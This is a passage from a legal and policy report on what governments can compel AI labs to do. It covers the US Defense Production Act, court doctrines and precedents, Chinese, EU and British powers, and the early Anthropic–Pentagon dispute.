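Most of these programmes did not aim to reach the frontier. Switzerland wanted a transparent model, India wanted wide access to compute, and the UAE has focused mainly on infrastructure and investments. The EU hopes that companies will train leading models in its gigafactories, none of which exists yet. Only South Korea set a target close to the frontier, and its 2027 project aims first to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which still trail the leading American models.

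These programmes are young, and their governments report spending and activity more readily than results. In its August update, India reported 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use, but these counts are weak evidence of how well they work. The UAE has not published what its models cost. South Korea's shortfall is easier to see because its government announced a numerical target and released test scores.

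## What US law lets the government order a firm to do

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a planned national strike. Managers stayed in their jobs and ran the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had acted unlawfully. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

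Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result and described three levels of presidential power:

- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.
- It is uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.
- It is weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president then wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

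Jackson placed the steel seizure at the weakest level. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle strikes and decided against it. It had also passed laws that let the government take property under conditions that Truman had not met. One of these laws was the Defense Production Act (DPA), then less than two years old. The government's lawyers had called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

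An order to an AI lab therefore has a much stronger legal basis if officials can point to a statute that authorizes it. The Defense Production Act is the obvious candidate, but Congress has since removed some of the powers it contained in 1952.

### What remains of the Defense Production Act

The DPA began with seven titles, and Congress renewed only three of them in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress formally repealed the other four in 2009 (U.S. Code, 2023).

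| Title | Power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defence orders first, make firms accept them, allocate goods and services | In force |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies | In force |
| IV | Set price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and property loans | Lapsed in 1953 |
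| VII | Demand information, arrange voluntary agreements, review foreign investment | In force |

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the part that compels firms. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require any firm capable of performing a defence contract to accept it and perform it before other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as seem necessary or appropriate (quoted in Baker, 2021, *A DPA for the 21st Century*).

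The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* defines "national defense" broadly, including energy production, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition to subsidise favoured industries.

The government uses some of these powers constantly and others hardly at all. Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that the Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, mostly to give its orders priority. Allocation has been rare since the Korean War, when officials rationed metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Baker also found surprisingly little litigation, and most of the leading cases date from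 the 1950s, so a court would have few precedents to follow in a dispute over an AI model.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents two findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential, and that the government could not otherwise get enough of it without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. But the text Baker quotes requires these findings only when the government wants to control a material's general distribution in that market. On that reading, the president could order one lab to supply the military without making either finding.

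A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large lab, but the prison term would matter to its executives.

### A short renewal

Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it until 11 December with one sentence in a stopgap spending law, which the Congressional Record (2026) reproduces. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it took effect the next day. No news of a longer renewal had emerged by early December, less than a week before the extension was due to end.

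Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the Defense Production Act in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few provisions never expire, including the one on foreign investment and the one that protects firms from liability for obeying an order. The power to compel a firm does expire. If the president gave a lab an order during a lapse, the order would no longer have Congress's authorisation and would fall to one of Jackson's lower levels.

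A House bill would renew the DPA until September 2031 but let the president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one. The new condition might restrain presidents less than it seems to, since they declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once.

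### Serving the government first

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. In response, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein published the most detailed public analysis of what such an order could require, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He concludes that what the DPA allows depends on exactly what the government demands.

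The mildest demand would be for priority. A lab that sells access to its model would have to process the military's requests before other customers', using the same model on the same terms. Rozenshtein considers this power well established, and agencies already use it to buy software and computing services. Title I also lets the president make a firm accept a government contract it is capable of fulfilling, so the demand could reach a lab that has no such contract. The DPA would protect the lab from claims for damages by customers who had to wait.

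The lab's best objection would be to the amount ordered. If the government ordered so much computing time that the lab had to turn away most of its commercial customers, the order would begin to look like control of the civilian market, for which the president would need to make the extra findings.

The priority power can also help a lab. Baker suggests the government might use it to secure chips or cloud computing. If officials gave priority to a cloud company's defence work with one lab, a rival that had reserved the same chips would have to wait and could not recover damages from the cloud company.

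### Dropping contractual limits on use

Hegseth wanted to remove the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in Anthropic's contract. In January 2026 he had given the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The government might therefore demand the existing model, Claude, without those limits.

The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, because the model's weights and abilities would not change. It could rely on the allocation power, which has broad language about conditions. The DPA's history also helps the government. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, observes that the DPA seems to provide for fairly heavy-handed economic control, as one would expect of a wartime law.

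Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody. The Title I regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The DPA itself forbids suppliers from imposing different terms on priority orders than on comparable orders, which implies that the government should normally get the same terms as other customers. A lab that had waived its limits for a favoured customer would find this argument much harder to make.

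Under an exception in the regulation, however, the Commerce Department can direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. The main issue is therefore the allocation power, and no court has decided whether "conditions" can include the purposes for which the government uses a product.

Experts disagree about who would win. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the wording arguably favours the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, is more confident that the government would lose. He says in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that nobody has ever used the law to dictate a company's terms of service. The lack of precedent weakens the government's case but doesn't decide it, because officials have seldom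 used the allocation power at all.

### Retraining the model

Even if a contract let the military use a model for any lawful purpose, the model might still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to. The government might then demand that the developer retrain the model to stop refusing.

An order to retrain a model would be much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Baker notes that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make, but argues that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

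The text of the DPA gives the government an argument, because it defines "services" to include the development of critical technology, and retraining is a kind of development. The government could also question whether an unrestricted model would be a new product. In 2025 Anthropic released versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Labs also commonly train versions without safeguards for internal testing, so a lab may already have an unrestricted model even if it has never sold one.

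The DPA excludes employment contracts, so the president can give a company an order but cannot use Title I to make its researchers stay and carry it out. This weakens the order in practice, because a lab may depend on a few dozen people who understand how it trains its models. DuPont, by contrast, could build a plutonium works with engineers it hired for the purpose. A lab might also obey the order badly, and officials would struggle to prove that the poor results were deliberate.

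### Handing over the weights

The most severe demand would be for the model's weights. With a copy, the government could run the model in secret, retrain it without the lab's help and keep using it after the contract ended.

The government might cite the Defense Production Act's definition of "materials", which includes products and related technical information, and say it was allocating a copy of the model to the military. It could add that labs already put their models on secure government computers. If a lab lets some customers run its model on their own machines, an order for the same arrangement would resemble an ordinary priority order.

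The lab's strongest reply is that Title II of the DPA contained a separate power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. If the allocation power had already let the government take whatever it wanted, Title II would have added little. On this view, an order to surrender the weights would conflict with the implied will of Congress, as Truman's order to seize the steel mills did.

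That argument is good but not decisive. Allocation normally directs what a firm supplies and to whom, and the government could say it was buying a copy while the lab kept the original. Congress has also left in place Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a firm that refuses. The section was written for factories, and a court would have to decide whether a data centre is a plant and whether a trained model is among the "articles or materials" it covers.

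If a lab publishes its model's weights, the military can download them like anyone else. A government demand for weights would matter most for the strongest American models, whose weights are secret.

### When courts expect clear permission

Some of these demands would depend on courts reading old statutes broadly enough to cover new technology. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear permission from Congress before they accept that a statute gives officials a power of vast economic or political importance.

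The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to tariffs in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most countries under a 1977 emergency law that allows the president to "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorise tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

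Rozenshtein thinks the major questions doctrine would hurt the government more as its demands moved further from priority access to existing products. A lab would therefore have a better chance of using the doctrine against an order to retrain a model than against one for priority access, but it could not count on succeeding. Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct industry, whereas the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 never mentions tariffs. The government could also argue that the doctrine does not apply to national defence, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy.

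The closest precedents for an order to retrain a model are two disputes over locked iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the phone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and objected that the software would endanger other customers' phones. The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order.

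A magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case. The government had relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The judge concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". This case also ended without a ruling on appeal, because investigators obtained the passcode.

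Rozenshtein points out that the government would have a stronger position under the DPA than under the All Writs Act. The All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, while the DPA explicitly grants a power to compel production. A lab could still cite the Apple cases as examples of judges hesitating to make a company build something that defeats its own product's safeguards. But two magistrates reached different results, so the cases are weak support for a firm rule.

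### Payment for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment's takings clause would apply to model weights if they counted as property, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) suggests that they would.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data about its pesticides. Federal law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use it to assess other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government could owe Monsanto compensation for data submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted when the rules gave the company no reason to expect secrecy.

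The ruling is less protective than it sounds, because Monsanto could not stop the agency from using the data and had to seek payment afterwards. A lab in the same position might get money but not its secret back. A lab that submits a model for government testing may also give up its claim if the rules announced in advance let officials keep or share what they learn.

Compensation would be hard to calculate. Courts generally base it on the owner's loss. Suppose a secret model is worth $50 billion and the military would have paid $1 billion to use it (both figures invented). If the government takes a copy and keeps it secure, the lab can still sell to everyone else, and its loss may be about $1 billion. If the copy leaks, the loss could approach $50 billion, but the lab might have to show that the government caused the leak.

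In the steel case, *Youngstown*, Justice William O. Douglas argued that only Congress can commit public money, so only Congress can authorise a seizure that the public would have to pay for. A court could therefore block a taking that no statute allowed, even if the president offered a fair price. An ordinary priority order raises much less difficulty because the government pays for what it receives.

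### Whether training a model is speech

A lab could also argue that an order to retrain its model would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. Anthropic chooses principles for Claude and trains it to follow them. If those choices are like an editor's, an order to remove Claude's objections to certain weapons would force the company to express something it opposes.

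*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this argument some support. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could moderate users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that selecting and arranging posts according to a company's own standards is expression protected by the First Amendment. The majority did not decide whether this covers algorithms that respond only to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the same protection would apply if a company left the decisions to an AI system. An AI lab's written principles look like human choices, but it is harder to say whose choice a particular answer from its model is.

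The government could answer with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had objected to a federal law that made universities give military recruiters equal access or lose funding. The Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that it regulated what the schools did and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' message for the schools' own. Officials might likewise argue that they want a tool for soldiers, and that a classified system's answers would not convey a message from the lab to the public. The lab would reply that the recruiters brought their own message, whereas the lab would have to create the system's new behaviour itself. Rozenshtein calls the issue unsettled.

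A lab has a different claim if officials punish it for what it says publicly. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade companies but may not use threats of enforcement to suppress views they dislike. This rule would protect a chief executive's criticism of autonomous weapons better than a lab's refusal to supply them. Even when the rule applies, a lab might not recover damages, since an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from them.

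### Demands for information

The government can usually force a firm to disclose information more easily than it can force it to make a product. Title VII of the DPA lets the government survey industries and issue subpoenas. The answers stay confidential if either the firm or the president directs it, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. When President George H.W. Bush renewed the DPA in 1992, he warned that the survey power could intrude on business owners and workers in peacetime.

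President Biden's 2023 order made much more ambitious use of the Defense Production Act. It required developers to report safety-test results and their plans for protecting the weights for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶, would have been well over the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

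Critics objected that a defence law was a poor basis for general AI regulation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that worries about discrimination and job losses had helped drive Biden's order, whose testing and reporting duties rested on the DPA. Republicans called the duties overreach. Hegseth's threat involved Title I, which is far more coercive, but Biden's order still helps the Pentagon by making it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA doesn't apply to AI.

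The government can also obtain information through consumer protection law. In October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating both companies for possible violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

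The FTC can demand information from a company without first proving a violation. The company can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow the demand, but if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts generally enforce an agency's demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. This standard is easy to meet, so a lab has a better chance of narrowing a demand than of defeating it.

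An FTC investigation can eventually affect a company's models too. Companies often settle by accepting an order that may last 20 years. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission could use this power to make a lab change how it tests, describes or trains a product, but not to make it build a weapon, because the commission's case has to concern unfair or deceptive practices.

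### Why a doubtful threat can work

A lab that received a DPA order would probably obey under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and ask a court to suspend the order. Bullock expects this response, and a judge could rule on the request within days. But the lab would have to weigh the burden of a court fight even if it expected to win.

Let *C* be the cost to the lab of giving in, *F* the cost of fighting and *p* the chance that the government wins. Giving in costs *C*. Fighting costs *F* in any case, and on average another *pC*, because a lab that loses has to obey as well. The lab saves money by giving in when:

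*F* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose giving in would cost $100 million and the government has only a 20 percent chance of winning. The lab still does better to give in if the fight would cost more than $80 million. Lawyers alone would rarely cost that much, but *F* also includes lost contracts, nervous investors, distracted managers and bad relations with the officials who control permits and export licences. If those losses came to $150 million, the lab would save money by giving in even to a threat with no legal basis.

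The government also has a reason to threaten an order without issuing one. If it issued the order and lost in court, every other firm would know the limit of its power. Baker observes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." When Hegseth made his threat, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so Anthropic would have had to fight an order alone.

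A lab may still resist. A quick court order can reduce the harm it suffers by fighting, and if giving in drives away researchers or loses customers' trust, the lab may lose much more than the value of one contract. Officials can also weaken their own threat, as the Pentagon's did when they called Anthropic a supply chain risk while describing its technology as important enough to commandeer. Anthropic refused the terms. Hegseth's deadline passed without a Defense Production Act order, and the Pentagon turned to the procurement laws that let it exclude a supplier.

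## What the law allows in China, the European Union and Britain

An American lab that thinks a government order is unlawful can ask a judge to suspend it. Chinese officials have broader powers over labs, and a lawsuit is much less likely to stop them. The European Union can take a model off the market but has almost no power to make a lab build or supply one. British ministers have strong powers in particular situations, and Parliament can give them more in a day.

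### The dispute over China's intelligence law

Foreign governments worry most about Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which organisations and citizens must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads this as a duty to help gather intelligence, whereas an earlier law mainly required people to help prevent spying. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand such help, and Article 17 lets them commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings. Officials can also punish anyone who "obstructs" their work. The law does not define obstruction, so a refusal to help might count. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, published in The Strategist, reproduces a counter-espionage rule that treated refusal by anyone legally obliged to help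 as an intention to obstruct.

Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese laws into English, argued in 2024 that foreigners read too much into Article 7. The article carries no penalty of its own. It requires citizens to help only "according to law", which may bring in limits from other statutes, such as the personal information law. Article 11 also suggests that intelligence work is limited to harmful conduct with foreign links.

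The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun defended Huawei on similar grounds, telling the Financial Times that the law does not compel "malicious activities". Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the firm's argument "disingenuous" because Huawei would still have to cooperate with intelligence work in some way. Another Beijing lawyer, Wang Congwei, said the company "cannot refuse".

Daum's reading fits the text better, but it gives a lab less protection than it seems to. The main disagreement is over whether companies have a general duty to take part in intelligence work. A lab would worry about a direct request from security officials, and Daum accepts that a company could hardly resist one.

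Officials don't need Article 7 to get data. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021) requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Officials must first go through "strict approval formalities". The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which seems wide enough to cover a model's weights. Neither law clearly lets officials order a lab to train a new model.

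### Registration, takeovers and exit bans in China

Chinese regulators can also stop a public release. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a double filing requirement under which the provider of a generative AI service files its algorithm with the national internet regulator and the service itself with the provincial one. The duty covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and 796 services had completed the process by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Models that a lab uses only internally are exempt.

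The state can also undo a sale. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent developer that had started in China and moved to Singapore. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the companies to unwind the deal. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the sale had already closed and Meta had absorbed Manus's operations, and that the one-sentence order gave no reasons.

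The agency appears to have used China's rules on foreign investment, which cover takeovers in "key technologies". *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that Chinese officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, rather than where it is headquartered. Sending algorithms or source code abroad may also require an export licence, but O'Melveny notes that the export rules could not have reversed a change of ownership.

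Zhou compares this system with CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, because both have wide discretion to block a deal on security grounds. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) an American appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

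Chinese officials can also bar individuals from leaving the country. In March, they barred two of Manus's founders, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 gives ministries a more specific power to do this. Article 4 lets them bar a citizen who has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

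Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials cannot ban someone merely because of their job or employer. The person must also receive written reasons and be told how to seek redress, but officials may withhold this notice if it could affect national security, an exception that could easily cover AI research. Other bans in the same article last six months to three years, but this one has no set term.

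The Chinese government presents the regulation as protection for travellers. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity. In China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), Guo Yongliang of the China People's Police University points to clearer channels for seeking remedies. The regulation may be an improvement on an unexplained ban for someone accused of a violation.

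Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that China's travel limits apply to people whom officials consider strategically important, not only to those who break export rules. These limits do not force researchers to keep working for a lab, but they make it harder to join a foreign one.

### What a Chinese lawsuit is worth

Chinese companies can and do sue government agencies, but courts cannot hear cases about acts of state such as national defence. The law also bars any challenge to some security decisions. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) gives the example of data security reviews, whose results are final. Under the intelligence law, a company can complain that an agency has exceeded its powers, but it may have to complain to the agency itself, and Tanner found no procedure for suspending a demand while the complaint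 is considered.

Even where a Chinese court can hear the case, it may not decide it on the law. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, says in U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke* that Chinese courts try to minimise social disruption and treat legal rules as secondary. His evidence comes mostly from ordinary injury cases, where judges often split the loss regardless of fault. A company would presumably find it even harder to win a dispute with the security services.

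Money and good lawyers don't solve this. Clarke gives the example of Jack Ma, who disappeared from public view for months after criticising financial regulators. A Chinese lab therefore has more to gain from persuading officials, directly or through its party committee, than from suing them. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training, and there is no sign that it needed a court to do so.

### The European Union's limited power to command

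EU institutions have little power to requisition anything, because each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The EU's nearest equivalents to the Defense Production Act apply only in declared crises.

The Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require chip factories to fill crisis-related orders first if the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, have declared a chip crisis. The power applies only to factories that have a special status under the act or accepted this duty in return for public money. They receive a fair price and are not liable to customers whose orders are delayed, but can face daily fines for disobeying. An AI lab could gain from such a requirement only as a chip buyer, and Nvidia's best chips come from factories outside the EU.

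A broader law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, began to apply in May 2026. If the Council declares an emergency, the Commission can ask companies to prioritize orders for goods the EU urgently needs. A company may refuse, and it risks a fine only if it accepts the request and then fails to carry it out. The law therefore offers companies inducements and legal protection but does not compel them to accept. Access to an AI model over the internet would also be hard to classify as a good.

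A European lab has more to fear from its own government than from the EU. France's military planning law of 2023, for instance, lets the state require companies to perform defence contracts before other work and requisition goods and services under a serious threat. The French government could therefore give Mistral an order that the EU has no power to give.

### Europe's power to restrict a model

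The Commission has much stronger powers over AI models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also require a lab to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

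The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Grok 3 took about 40 times that amount, while Switzerland's Apertus falls below the threshold.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July, three days after its publication (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL warned its members not to mistake this for a general slowdown in enforcement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that when the same company or corporate group develops both an AI system and the model it is built on, the AI Office now has exclusive authority over the system. The office therefore supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. National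 authorities keep some cases, including those in certain sectors with their own regulators, according to a European Parliament summary.

These powers let the Commission stop or change a product, but not order a company to make one. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a European lab refusing a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract. A lab can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court and ask the court to suspend it.

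### Ownership and subsidies in Europe

EU law doesn't prevent a government from nationalising a lab, because Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves each country free to choose between public and private ownership. But a government that owns shares still has to follow the EU's other rules. Since 2002 the EU's Court of Justice has struck down many golden shares because the special rights they gave governments discouraged investors from other member states. A French version of ByteDance's arrangement would be open to the same challenge.

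EU state aid rules restrict what a government may give a lab. The government generally has to notify the European Commission of a large subsidy and wait for approval, which the Commission can refuse even if both the government and the lab want the subsidy. The Commission can also make a company repay unlawful aid with interest. Buying shares is not aid if a private investor would have accepted the same terms. If a government paid €1.2 billion for a stake that a private investor would value at €1 billion (invented figures), the extra €200 million could be aid.

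The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation, paid in good time, when the state takes someone's property. The Charter binds national governments only when they are applying EU law, but national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights give similar protection. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), shareholders in nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies argued that Britain had paid them far too little. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Britain, holding that governments have wide discretion over compensation and need not always pay full market value.

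### Takeovers and emergencies in Britain

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can block a takeover, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. AI is one of 17 sectors in which a buyer must get approval before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company. Ministers can also review purchases of assets such as software or patents.

The power applies only to acquisitions, so ministers could not use it to give instructions to an independent lab. They also could not use it to reverse Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it covers only deals completed after 11 November 2020. A company can ask the High Court to review an order, but judges defer heavily to ministers on security. In 2024 the court upheld an order requiring LetterOne, an investment company with Russian shareholders, to sell a broadband business.

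Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader powers. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, they can make regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, they lapse after 30 days, and courts can strike them down. No government has used the power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is unclear how it would apply to a data centre or an AI model.

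British ministers with a majority in Parliament may not need existing powers to direct a company, because they can pass a new law quickly. In April 2025 Parliament passed a law in a single day that let the business secretary direct steel companies, to stop British Steel's owner from closing its blast furnaces. President Truman had no such law behind him when he seized American steel mills in 1952. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, although they can declare it incompatible with human rights.

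### Apple and the secret notice

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice requiring a communications company to change its service so that officials can use their surveillance powers. This power is available in ordinary times and could apply to AI labs. A senior judge has to approve the notice first, and the government must contribute to the company's costs. The company must not reveal that it has received a notice.

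Apple received such a notice in early 2025, according to press reports. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional service that encrypts files stored online so that even Apple cannot read them. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* reports that a few weeks after the notice leaked, Apple stopped offering the service to new users in Britain and told existing users they would have to turn it off.

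Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of a hearing secret, but the judges refused to hide the basic facts of the case, Computer Weekly reported. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data (JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*). A court filing later that month still described the order as covering customers anywhere in the world (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*).

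The tribunal dismissed Apple's case that autumn. *End of Apple’s UK encryption dispute sheds little light* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the dismissal to a technicality, so the judges never ruled on whether the notice was lawful. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that had supported Apple's first complaint, says the company had brought a second by August 2026.

Apple withdrew the product instead of building the access, which left its British customers with weaker protection. A large American lab could do the same, and might also get help from the US government. A British start-up would find it much harder to leave the British market. A chatbot provider might count as a communications company, in which case a notice could require it to provide access to users' conversations. The British government could not easily use a notice to make a company retrain a model for the armed forces, because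 the purpose of a notice must be to support surveillance.

### The powers compared

Statutes show a government's formal powers, but its control in practice may be greater or less than they suggest. Chinese employers have collected researchers' passports without any published order, while British ministers have never used their emergency power to requisition property.

| Power | Trigger | Compensation | Review by courts |
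|---|---|---|---|
| China: demand data | National security or a criminal investigation | None specified | Possible in principle, of little practical use |
| China: undo a foreign takeover | Risk to national security | None specified | None, the decision is final |
| China: bar a researcher from leaving | Breach of technology rules that may endanger security | None specified | Redress in principle, but officials may withhold notice in security cases |
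| EU: put chip orders first | Chip crisis declared by the Council | Fair price | EU courts |
| EU: restrict or withdraw a model | Breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | None | EU courts, which can suspend the decision |
| Britain: block or undo a takeover | Risk to national security | None as of right | High Court, with much deference to ministers |
| Britain: requisition property | Serious emergency | Optional under the act | Courts can strike down the regulations |
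| Britain: require access for surveillance | Notice that a minister and a judge consider necessary | Contribution to costs | Tribunal, partly in secret |

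## The court fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sued after the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier in March 2026. By December one federal court had ruled that the government acted illegally, and another had upheld the exclusion.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had started well. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

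In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of 9 January 2026 made the request general policy.

### The dispute over two limits

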